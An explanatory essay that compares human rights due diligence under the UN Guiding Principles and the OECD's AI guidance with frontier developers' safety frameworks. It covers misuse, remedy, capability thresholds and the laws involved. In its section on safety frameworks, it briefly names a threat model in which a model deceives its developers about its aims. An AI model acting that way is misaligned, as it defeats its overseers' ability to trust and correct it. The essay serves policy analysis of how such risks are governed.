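# Does human rights due diligence fit the risks of frontier AI?

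## What human rights due diligence and AI safety frameworks require

Human rights due diligence (HRDD) is the continuing process by which a company identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for the harm its business does to human rights. HRDD took its present form in a 2011 United Nations standard and is best known for its use in global supply chains, such as those for clothing. In February 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published guidance that applies the process to companies that develop and use AI, including the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models.

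Since 2023, a dozen AI companies have published their own safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models, such as help with building a biological weapon. People disagree about how these frameworks should relate to human rights due diligence (HRDD). Some think HRDD can be adapted for AI developers, while others think catastrophic risk needs the separate safety frameworks. Critics of both approaches argue that managing risk is the wrong basis for protecting rights.

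### Origins of the UN standard

John Ruggie (2011) writes in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, his final report to the UN Human Rights Council, that business and human rights joined the global agenda in the 1990s, when private companies expanded rapidly across borders. Some of the best-known cases of that decade concerned child labour and dangerous conditions at factories that made shoes and clothing for Western brands. The brands mostly did not own the factories, so a rule covering only a company's own conduct would have missed much of the harm.

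A UN expert body first drafted a set of Norms that would have bound companies directly under international law, with duties as broad as those states accept when they ratify human rights treaties. Business groups and human rights groups disagreed about the draft, few governments supported it, and the UN Commission on Human Rights declined to act on it. In 2005 the Commission instead created the post of Special Representative, which Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, held until 2011. After three years of research and consultation he made a single recommendation, a framework called "Protect, Respect and Remedy", and the Human Rights Council welcomed it unanimously in 2008. The Council then asked him for practical guidance on implementing it. Ten companies tested the due diligence provisions internally before he submitted the final text.

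The result was the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), or UNGPs, which the Council endorsed in June of that year. They have three pillars:

- States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, companies included, through policy, regulation and the courts.
- Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. They should avoid infringing people's rights and address the harm they are involved in, and HRDD is the main process for doing so.
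- People whose rights a company has harmed should have access to effective remedy, judicial or otherwise.

The UNGPs created no new obligations in international law, but the responsibility to respect human rights applies to every company, whatever its size or sector, and goes beyond compliance with national law. It covers all internationally recognised human rights, at a minimum those in the International Bill of Human Rights and the core labour principles of the International Labour Organization.

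### Involvement, leverage and severity

HRDD focuses on adverse impacts, meaning actual or potential harm to people's enjoyment of their rights. The OECD calls potential impacts "risks" and describes this approach as outward-facing, because the risks are to people, society and the environment. Under the UNGPs, a company may include HRDD in its ordinary risk management only if that process covers risks to rightsholders, the people whose rights are at stake, as well as risks to the company.

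What a company owes depends on how it is involved. Under Principle 13 it should avoid "causing or contributing to adverse human rights impacts through their own activities". It should also try to prevent or mitigate impacts that a business relationship links directly to its operations, products or services, "even if they have not contributed to those impacts". Each degree of involvement carries its own duties, which the OECD sets out in similar terms:

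- A company that causes an impact must stop or prevent it, and must remedy any harm that has already happened.
- A company contributes if its activities do the harm in combination with those of others, or if it causes, facilitates or incentivises someone else to do it. The contribution has to be substantial. The company must end its own part, use its leverage to reduce what remains, and remedy its share of the harm.
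- A company is directly linked if the harm reaches its products, services or operations only through a business relationship. It must use its leverage. It need not provide remedy itself, though it may take a role in doing so.

According to the OECD, a buyer that keeps purchasing from a harmful supplier without taking steps to mitigate the harm may, over time, go from being directly linked to the harm to contributing to it.

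Leverage is the ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. A company should use the leverage it has and, if that is too little, try to gain more, for instance by offering incentives or acting with other firms. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing what harm leaving would do.

Few companies can deal with every impact at once, so under Principle 24 they should begin with "those that are most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable". Severity consists of scale (how grave the impact is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediable character (the limits on restoring people to their situation before the harm). It is judged relative to the company's other impacts. The OECD ranks by likelihood as well as severity. A developer whose system presents one unlikely but very severe risk and one likely but milder risk must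 show that it is considering and monitoring both and has processes to respond to whichever it judges more significant at the time.

### The six steps in a garment supply chain

Principle 17 gives due diligence four components: assessing impacts, acting on the findings, tracking the response and communicating it. The OECD's version has six steps because it adds a policy commitment at the start and remediation at the end, which the UNGPs list as separate duties. Companies are meant to carry out the steps simultaneously and keep repeating them.

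Suppose a clothing company buys shirts from a factory it does not own. Two thousand people work there, in a building with cracked pillars and too few fire exits.

**Embed.** The company's leadership approves a public human rights policy and makes a senior manager responsible for it. The company writes building safety into supplier contracts and changes how it rewards purchasing staff, since a buyer whose bonus depends only on price has a strong incentive to ignore unsafe buildings.

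**Identify.** The company has hundreds of suppliers, too many to examine in equal depth, so it starts where the risk is most significant, such as places with weak building inspection. It sends engineers to the shirt factory. It also talks to the workers and their union in their own language, because Principle 18 calls for "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups". Then it works out how it is involved in the danger. If it has only bought shirts on ordinary terms, it is directly linked to the danger. If it has placed rush orders that the factory could meet only by crowding more machines onto an overloaded floor, it is contributing. If it owned and ran the factory, it would be causing the danger itself. The danger is clearly severe because a collapse could kill people, it would threaten everyone in the building, and deaths cannot be remedied. The company therefore gives the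 factory priority over, for example, another supplier's late overtime payments, which that supplier can still make.

**Stop or prevent.** Under Principle 19, the right action depends on how the company is involved in the harm and how much leverage it has. The company ends the rush orders, which were its own contribution. It uses its leverage to address the rest by making new orders conditional on repairs, offering a longer contract so that the owner can finance them, and asking the factory's other customers to do the same. The OECD treats leaving as a last resort, for cases where mitigation has failed or is not feasible, or where the impact is severe enough to justify it. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change before it decides whether to stay. Before leaving, it also has to consider how two thousand people would support themselves if the orders stopped.

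**Track.** The company has to check that the repairs took place. Under Principle 20 it uses suitable indicators, here perhaps a second structural survey and a count of blocked exits, and draws on "feedback from both internal and external sources", including the workers.

**Communicate.** Principle 21 calls for formal reporting where the risks are severe, with information "sufficient to evaluate the adequacy of an enterprise's response". The report must not expose the workers who complained.

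**Remediate.** Suppose a floor gives way before the repairs are finished and injures forty people. If the company's rush orders contributed to the harm, under Principle 22 it should provide for remediation or cooperate in it "through legitimate processes". That could mean paying medical costs and lost earnings, funding rehabilitation, apologising, and changing its ordering practices to prevent a recurrence. If the company was only directly linked to the harm, it does not have to pay, but the OECD still expects it to press the factory owner to provide remedy. The injured workers can also go to court, and a company's own complaints procedure must not bar them from doing so.

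The OECD's 2026 guidance applies these six steps to AI, including to customers' misuse of AI systems and the remedy due afterwards. It addresses suppliers of inputs such as data, chips and capital; companies that design, develop, deploy or operate AI systems, including frontier developers; and businesses that use AI systems. The guidance is voluntary for companies, but governments have committed to promoting the due diligence framework it is based on.

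### What a safety framework contains

HRDD starts with people and works back to the company, whereas a safety framework starts with the model. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to publish one that September, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do the same. By December 2025 twelve had done so, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

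AI safety frameworks start with a threat model, a plausible path from a model's abilities to catastrophic harm. The three most common are that a model helps someone develop a biological weapon, that it automates or strengthens cyberattacks, perhaps on critical infrastructure, and that it speeds up AI development itself by automating expert research. Some companies add others, such as large-scale manipulation or a model that deceives its developers about its aims. Cohere and NVIDIA also list unlawful discrimination, which most of the other companies leave out.

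The company uses its threat models to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its thresholds at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can be connected to laboratory equipment and engineer a biological threat without human intervention.

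Evaluations then measure what a model can do. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much novices benefited from access to the model, tested whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored its answers on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. A careless test can understate a model's capabilities, and seven of the twelve companies say they intend to draw them out fully. Nine specify when they will test, typically during training, before deployment and after release.

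The safeguards are security measures and deployment mitigations. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's controls. Deployment mitigations limit what users can get out of the model. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company is supposed to halt deployment or development. METR counts nine policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risk, and at "Critical" it requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

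A recent case shows the mechanism in use. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. A judgement about what the model might be able to do started the process, without anyone having to be harmed first.

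All twelve policies provide for some oversight of the company's compliance and allow for revision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4, now includes published Risk Reports and provides for external review of them. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, has been able to request such a review and approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of changes. The nine elements that METR finds recurring across the frameworks do not include remedy for people who have been harmed.

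### Laws that require a published framework

Companies wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has made them compulsory for large frontier developers since January 2026. The statute, as reproduced by METR, requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the authorities within 15 days.

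From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in response to the Californian and European rules, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

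### The two systems compared

| | Human rights due diligence | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Rightsholders: anyone whose rights the company's business may affect, with particular attention to vulnerable groups | The public at large |
| Which harms count | Actual and potential impacts on any internationally recognised human right | Mainly severe or catastrophic harms within the company's threat models |
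| What triggers action | An adverse impact that the company causes, contributes to or is directly linked to; the most severe come first | Evidence that a model has reached a capability threshold, or that the company cannot rule this out |
| Who is consulted | Affected people and their representatives, and human rights experts | Mainly technical and subject experts; in some cases outside reviewers |
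| What is owed after harm | Remedy, if the company caused or contributed to the harm; use of leverage, if it was directly linked | No common commitment to remedy; incident reports where SB 53 or, from 2027, the RAISE Act applies |

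## The case for applying due diligence to AI developers: downstream misuse and remedy

Safety frameworks contain no shared commitment to people whom a model has already harmed, and supporters of HRDD see this gap as one of the best reasons to extend it to AI developers. These supporters include the OECD; B-Tech, a UN human rights office project on how the UNGPs apply to technology companies; the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a membership body concerned with privacy and free expression; and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society organisation. Their case is strongest where a developer knows its customer. It weakens as users become harder to identify, especially on remedy.

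### What due diligence would add

HRDD covers people whom a safety framework would rarely mention. In one of the OECD's examples, a company developing a system to detect skin cancer buys training images from a supplier whose workers label thousands of pictures, some of them graphic. Many of these workers report harm to their mental health. The developer is directly linked to that harm and should use its leverage as a buyer, much as a clothing brand would. HRDD also continues after release. Developers should plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, monitor how people use the system, take complaints, and review their assessment when they enter a new country or launch a new product.

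Frontier developers may also be an efficient place to apply due diligence. The OECD uses the term "control points" for the few companies that do business with many others in an industry, and it gives foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, as a possible example. In principle, a developer that hosts its own model has more leverage over its customers than most clothing brands have over their suppliers. The developer can see what customers do with the model, change the model's behaviour for all of them, and cut off any one of them, while a clothing brand has to trace hundreds of factories that each have other buyers.

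Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that treating AI risk as a technical problem favours technical fixes over questions of rights, accountability and remedy. HRDD is meant to correct this by consulting affected people before a company makes its major decisions. The OECD concedes that a company with hundreds of AI systems may be unable to consult people about each one, and allows it to consult at a higher level and apply the lessons to individual products. This concession matters a good deal for a general-purpose model, which could affect almost anyone.

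AI agents, which take actions instead of only providing information, strengthen the case for repeated due diligence. In *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments*, Yang (2026) reports on a GNI discussion at which Marlena Wisniak of ECNL explained that a person may give an agent access to some data without foreseeing how it will use the data or which other agents it will pass tasks to. Agents also change as they accumulate memory and gain access to tools. ECNL therefore wants companies to assess them by use case and sector, throughout their life, and to give the most scrutiny to uses such as policing and immigration enforcement, where the people affected are least able to object. Several safety frameworks also provide for testing after release, but they test for dangerous capabilities, and an agent that combines biometric matching with immigration case files could do serious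 harm without reaching any capability threshold.

The OECD's cross-references support its claim to be filling a gap on remedy. For each step of due diligence, the OECD lists the matching provisions in other frameworks. The list for identifying risks has eighteen entries, while the list for remediation has seven: guidance from ASEAN, Australia, Singapore and the UK, the EU's Digital Services Act, the EU's due diligence directive, and the UNGPs. It does not include the EU AI Act, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI, or the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Even the count of seven slightly overstates how much other frameworks offer on remedy, because two of the seven are already due diligence standards and the entry for the Digital Services Act refers to its article on terms and conditions.

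### A trial of the method on five models

A developer could accept all this and still not know how to assess a model's effect on human rights. In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) tried to turn the UNGPs into a way to measure it. Their method has three stages: choosing a task in which a model could plausibly affect people's rights, designing metrics for the scale, scope and likelihood of the harm, and interpreting the results separately for each right.

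The researchers tested this approach on news headlines. During a US presidential debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers took one article about the claim from each of 14 outlets and asked five models to write headlines for them, using 12 versions of the instruction. They checked whether each headline corrected the claim. This measured scale, since an uncorrected falsehood does more damage, and likelihood, since they could count how often it happened. For scope, they measured how often the uncorrected headlines named the group under attack.

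Of the headlines, 53.3% corrected the claim explicitly, 28.2% corrected it implicitly and 18.5% failed to correct it. The failure rate ranged from 12.8% for GPT-4o to 24.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made explicit corrections most often, but 72.8% of the headlines in which it failed to correct the claim mentioned ethnicity, compared with 51.9% for GPT-4o. A single accuracy score would not have shown that difference, which is the study's best evidence that a human rights method finds something ordinary testing would miss.

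The numbers are rough because a keyword program labelled the full set of headlines, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels about 79% of the time. Small gaps between models therefore mean little. One headline given as an example of a failure to correct the claim never states the claim, and is about the mayor of another Ohio city and its growing Haitian population. Raman and colleagues also left remediability out of their metrics, because it depends on who is using the model and cannot be judged from the output.

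The researchers stress that their results apply to the task they tested and may not carry over to medicine, law or education. They say they kept the study narrow deliberately, because a company needs conclusions only about the use it is assessing. This is reasonable for a newspaper choosing a headline tool, but the developer of a general-purpose model would have to identify every important use and study each one separately. The trial also did not test misuse, since the journalists used the model as intended.

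### One seller, thousands of customers

The OECD recognises that the developer of a general-purpose system might be linked to harm through "hundreds or thousands of business relationships". It proposes that the developer prioritise by area of risk, as the clothing company did with its suppliers. The developer could set criteria that flag high-risk sales, look more closely at the buyer before approving such a sale, and let low-risk sales through with little delay. High-risk areas under existing frameworks include policing, border control, hiring, access to credit, and mental health advice for minors.

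The developer's responsibility depends on how it was involved in the harm. The OECD illustrates this with software for monitoring workers. Company X sells a system that analyses emails, camera footage and internal messages, and flags workers who are tired, aggressive or often negative about their employer. One buyer is a warehouse company that has reportedly been fined for union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. It uses the system to help identify and dismiss people it believes are organising a union. Company X has contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause harm, the design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made abuse more likely.

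A university obtains the same system for a productivity study, then also uses it to monitor its own staff without their informed consent. Company X has not contributed to this harm, because the use the university reported was unlikely to cause harm and nothing marked the university as a high-risk customer.

The two outcomes make sense, but they cover only a sale with everything wrong with it (the warehouse) and one with nothing foreseeably wrong with it (the university). Selling a general-purpose model to a customer with a bad record falls in between, because the model has many harmless uses and only the buyer is suspect. The example does not settle whether such a sale would count as contributing to harm.

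### Three users of the same model

Suppose a developer offers a general-purpose model through a paid service and also publishes the weights of a smaller version for anyone to download.

Due diligence works about as well for the warehouse company's case as it does for shirt supply chains. The company buys access to the paid service and builds a tool for sorting workers' messages. The developer never designed a surveillance product, but a basic check would have turned up the company's fine. The developer could then have refused the sale, banned the monitoring of union activity in the contract, or watched the account more closely. There is a good argument that it contributed to the harm if it did none of these things, but it is probably only directly linked if it did all of them and the customer deceived it. In either case, it can warn the customer, suspend the account or end the contract.

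A fraudster opens an account under a false name and uses the model to write messages that trick pensioners out of their savings. The developer can foresee that somebody will do this. The OECD gives "numerous reports" of misuse of similar systems as an example of what makes an impact foreseeable. But the developer cannot foresee which account will be used, and fraud is not confined to one sector that it could examine first. Its only leverage is to close the account, and the fraudster can then open another. The useful measures are identity checks, limits on the number of outputs, filters, and monitoring for suspicious patterns, all of which apply to the service as a whole. Whether the developer contributed to the harm would depend on whether those safeguards were good enough, and the guidance sets no standard for that. Stricter identity checks would also reduce honest users' privacy, which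 the developer has to count as an impact too under HRDD.

A stranger downloads the smaller model, removes its safeguards and runs it on a private computer to do the same thing. The developer may never learn that this person exists. The OECD's definition of deployment includes distributing open-source software, so the developer still has to do due diligence, but most of the recommended tools no longer work. The OECD acknowledges that licence terms are potentially difficult to enforce for fully downloadable systems. It suggests that a seller can keep some leverage by withholding updates, customer support or servers, but the stranger doesn't need any of them.

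The developer of an open-weight model can mitigate misuse mainly through its decision about publishing the weights. It can test the model for misuse first, release it in stages, or keep it closed. After publication, it can do little to mitigate harm, so due diligence, which is meant to be continuous, is reduced to one judgement before release. This is close to what a safety framework already involves. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that open-weight models raise concerns about "different uncontrolled harms", and listed safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps to fill.

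### A government as the customer

Leverage can also fail when the developer knows who the customer is. In February 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to let it use Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

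This is fairly close to what the OECD recommends when a country's law may permit what human rights standards forbid. A company should state its commitment to human rights openly, negotiate it before deployment if possible, and consider withdrawing if it cannot respect those rights. Anthropic kept itself out of the uses it objected to, but it is much less certain that it protected anyone from surveillance, because a government can use another supplier that accepts its terms.

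A state can also retaliate in ways that no factory owner could. Domino and Weedon recount that in June, shortly after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, a US export control directive led the company to suspend access. The directive was separate from the military contract, but it shows how much power the US government has over this supplier. The UNGPs assume that states will protect people from companies, but when the state itself does the harm, a company's leverage is a poor substitute for courts and legislatures.

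### Who owes remedy

Under the third pillar of the UNGPs, injured people can seek remedy from the courts, a public body such as an ombudsman, or the company itself. Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies also run National Contact Points, which hear complaints that a company has breached the guidelines but cannot order it to pay compensation. Drawing on B-Tech's work, the OECD notes that guaranteeing a harm will not recur could mean shutting down an AI system.

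Company X contributed to the dismissal of the warehouse organisers, so it should help compensate them for their losses. It does not owe the university's staff a remedy, although they were monitored with the same software. But it should press the university to provide one, as long as the harm is linked to its product. The staff still have a claim against the university, which caused the harm and is easy to find.

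The pensioners have no such fallback. The person who caused their loss has disappeared, and a developer that is merely directly linked need only use its leverage over that person, whom it cannot reach. Attribution therefore leaves a gap in remedy where misuse is most diffuse. It also gives developers a reason to describe themselves as directly linked, and under HRDD the company is the first to assess its own involvement.

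Victims who want to challenge that assessment need evidence. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that people often do not know that AI has affected them, and that AI systems are opaque, so it is unclear why they produced a given result. Gaps between regulators leave some people without redress. The committee also found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to prevent harm. It wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm. That would give developers more responsibility than the OECD's rule does in a case like the university's, where only the deployer must provide a remedy.

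Agents will make proof even harder. According to Yang, Wisniak is concerned that people may struggle to identify, document or contest the harm an agent has done. If agents from different companies have handled a task, a victim might have to establish which of them went wrong before knowing whom to sue.

Courts can order a company to provide remedy even if it disputes its involvement in the harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that its design was defective, and they asked for damages and for changes to the product to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to his death. The dispute is partly about foreseeability, as it would be under HRDD. The family knew which product Adam had used and had records of his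 conversations with it. Someone who has lost money to an anonymous fraudster usually wouldn't know which product was used or have records of its use, so even a victory for the Raines would do little for victims of diffuse misuse.

### Legal force and company practice

The OECD guidance is voluntary, and the laws that make due diligence compulsory are poorly suited to AI developers. France's 2017 duty of vigilance law applies to companies registered in France with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide, so it does not cover most developers run from the United States or China.

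The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive reaches further. Since amendments in early 2026, it covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and non-EU companies with turnover above €1.5 billion in the EU. Google, Microsoft and Meta are well above that threshold. Companies have until July 2029 to comply. The amendments also removed the directive's EU-wide rules on civil liability, so victims will have to rely on national law.

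The directive's treatment of downstream harm is the larger problem. It covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its suppliers. Downstream, it covers only partners that distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf, and not what customers do with the product. The directive could therefore require a developer to look into the working conditions of the people who label its data, but not into the warehouse company's surveillance of its staff.

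The UK committee wants to close that gap. It found that the British laws that could apply to AI take effect mainly at deployment (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). It recommends due diligence duties for everyone in the supply chain, graded by role and the gravity of the risk. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, systems that pose a high risk to human rights would also need approval before supply or deployment, and the EU AI Act might serve as a starting point for defining the duties. The government's deadline to respond has since passed without any commitments, Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

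Without a legal duty, companies have disclosed little. In 2023, the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on their social performance, found that 47 of 150 technology companies (31%) had published principles for their use of AI. According to the OECD, fourteen had done so since the previous round, after pressure from a group of investors. A statement of principles takes far less work than an assessment of a product's impact on human rights, and it gives an injured person almost nothing to use in a complaint.

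## The case for separate safety frameworks for catastrophic harm

Complaints, consultation and remedy all depend on people whom a company can identify and who survive the harm. An engineered pandemic might leave no such group. This is the main reason to think catastrophic risk needs its own safety frameworks, and it is a good one. But the frameworks companies have written deal with only part of the problem.

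No one seems to have argued outright that HRDD fails for catastrophic harm. This section reconstructs that argument from the design of HRDD and of safety frameworks, and from people who made parts of it for other purposes.

### Why due diligence might fail

HRDD relies heavily on records of past harm. The OECD recommends looking at incident databases, court cases, complaints and reports from human rights institutions to identify a system's risks. One of its examples of a likely impact is a chatbot that 20% of users say has shared violent content. There is no comparable record for AI-enabled pandemics, because none has happened. Other dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that irreversible or global harm would remove the feedback that made this possible.

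In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

A developer also has no particular group to consult about a catastrophic risk. The OECD expects companies to give priority in consultation to the people their activities are most likely to affect. For the clothing company, those people were the two thousand workers in the building, whereas a pandemic could affect everyone alive. A developer could ask a sample of the public how much risk they would accept, but few of them could say whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen.

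Remedy is meant to put people back where they would have been without the harm. It cannot do that for the dead, and the money to compensate their families would soon run out. At $1 million for each death, a million deaths would cost $1 trillion. A company that can lose no more than its own assets has too little reason to avoid a harm many times larger. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) similarly argues that tort law works after the event and so cannot prevent all harms without regulation alongside it.

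Finally, the OECD describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". It does not expect companies to resolve every risk at once, and it adjusts its expectations to their resources. This is reasonable for late overtime payments, which a supplier can correct the next month, but poorly suited to a model that could help someone start a pandemic. A single failure may cause irreversible harm, and a small developer could do as much damage as a large one.

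According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), much of the risk could stem from a few decisions, such as whether to start a final large training run or deploy a model. A stricter rule would be most useful for these decisions. A company can set conditions for them in advance, which is roughly what a safety framework does.

### A million deaths and 50,000 lost benefits

Suppose a developer has to decide which of two risks from its model to deal with first. Each year, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will use the model to cause a million deaths. A government office also uses the model to check benefit claims, and the model's errors are certain to wrongly cut off 50,000 people's benefits this year.

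The company could compare the risks by expected value, multiplying the size of each harm by its probability. The catastrophe would then count as 100 expected deaths a year, or one for every 500 people who lose their benefits, so it should come first if wrongly losing benefits is less than 1/500 as bad as dying. If the average person who dies loses 40 years of life, 1/500 of that is about 29 days. The company would therefore have to judge whether losing benefits is worse than losing a month of life, which it might be for someone who can no longer pay the rent or buy medicine.

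The answer also depends on a probability that nobody can measure:

| Yearly chance of a million deaths | Expected deaths a year | The catastrophe comes first if losing benefits is less bad than losing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about ten months of life |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about a month of life |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about three days of life |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, and their combined estimates matched those of forecasting platforms only to within an order of magnitude. A tenfold error is therefore quite possible, and it could easily reverse the ranking.

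A strict reading of the UNGPs avoids this problem by ranking harms by severity alone. The catastrophe comes first because death is graver than losing benefits, a million people is more than 50,000, and the office can repay the money but nobody can reverse a death. But it would still come first if its probability were 1 in 10 billion, and a company can always imagine something worse. The OECD avoids that result by also counting likelihood, but it gives no formula for combining likelihood with severity, so the company has to decide the ranking itself.

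Under HRDD, the ranking determines only the order in which the company addresses impacts. The company would still have to deal with the benefit errors, and if it had contributed to them, it would owe the claimants a share of the remedy. The OECD's examples of impacts with wide reach include a very similar case, in which a biased welfare system cancels financial aid for thousands of families.

A developer can apply a capability threshold without comparing the two harms. The developer tests whether the model can give novices meaningful help with a known biological threat. If it can, the developer must strengthen its safeguards, whether the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. This is an advantage because a company can test what a model can do but cannot observe the frequency of an event that has never happened. However, the benefit errors cross no threshold, so a company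 could follow its safety framework perfectly and do nothing for the 50,000 claimants.

### What the OECD guidance already covers

Defenders of HRDD can reply that it already prioritizes severe and irreversible harm, and that the OECD has adapted it to AI. The OECD's list of high-risk uses begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uses. The OECD suggests that developers who aren't confident they can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one. It also suggests securing model weights, looking for insider threats, attacking the system in tests to find its weaknesses, and releasing it gradually. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the company should stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk.

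This overlaps a lot with the safety frameworks, and some of the overlap is deliberate. For example, the OECD cites a GovAI survey of experts on AI safety when it advises using the latest alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model behave as its designers intend.

The guidance has no rule for when these measures become necessary. The OECD presents most of them as examples that will not suit every situation, and it leaves companies to set their own thresholds for tolerable risk. It says it takes a "risk-agnostic approach" so that the guidance will not go out of date. OECD Watch, a civil-society network that monitors the OECD's standards for companies, criticises the final text in *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI* for failing to identify AI's many human and environmental risks. A developer about to release a model that could help with a biological weapon would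 find that danger in the OECD's list, but the guidance sets no capability level at which the developer must hold the model back.

The idea of combining the two approaches predates the first company safety framework. In 2022, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, by Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, proposed additions to the NIST risk management framework. It recommended that developers include catastrophe in their impact assessments and not ignore a scenario just because they could not yet measure its probability. It also recommended that they start HRDD under the UNGPs as early as possible and set up a procedure for complaints and remedy.

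Barrett and colleagues saw the two concerns as connected, since catastrophes often hurt disadvantaged people most and many smaller harms can add up to a very large one. This connection eases the consultation problem a little, because a developer that cannot consult everyone who might catch a disease can still talk to groups who would struggle to get treatment. The proposal was less helpful for setting priorities, because the "high" category on its impact scale covered both individual deaths and catastrophic harm to society as a whole.

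Human rights law may also require action on catastrophic risk, but from governments. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that the right to life obliges states to regulate the potential existential risk from AI without waiting for full scientific certainty. They base this on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Even if they are right and catastrophic risk is a human rights matter, HRDD is not necessarily the best way to manage it, because a state might meet its obligation by making safety frameworks compulsory.

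### How the safety frameworks measure up

By the standards of HRDD, the frameworks are narrow. Bengio and colleagues report that only a minority cover discrimination or child abuse.

The companies' safety frameworks also involve few of the people at risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, and found that when the companies sought outside views, they generally turned to experts and third-party testers. Anthropic has since provided for external review of its Risk Reports, which could catch a bad assessment but does not give the public a say in how much risk is acceptable.

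Safety frameworks lack a common commitment to remedy. This hardly matters for a disaster that kills a million people, but it matters more for a smaller one. For example, a cyberattack that closed a hospital for a week would fall within most frameworks' subject matter, and a company could identify and compensate the affected patients.

The frameworks also do poorly as plans for preventing catastrophe, which is their purpose. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, all at the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing that process. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

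A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%. Companies could therefore avoid much of the shortfall by using methods that a competitor has already committed to. The gap between the median score and this combined score is largest in governance, where the median is 20% and the combined score is 75%. Seven of the companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. In risk analysis, the combined score is only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do risk analysis well.

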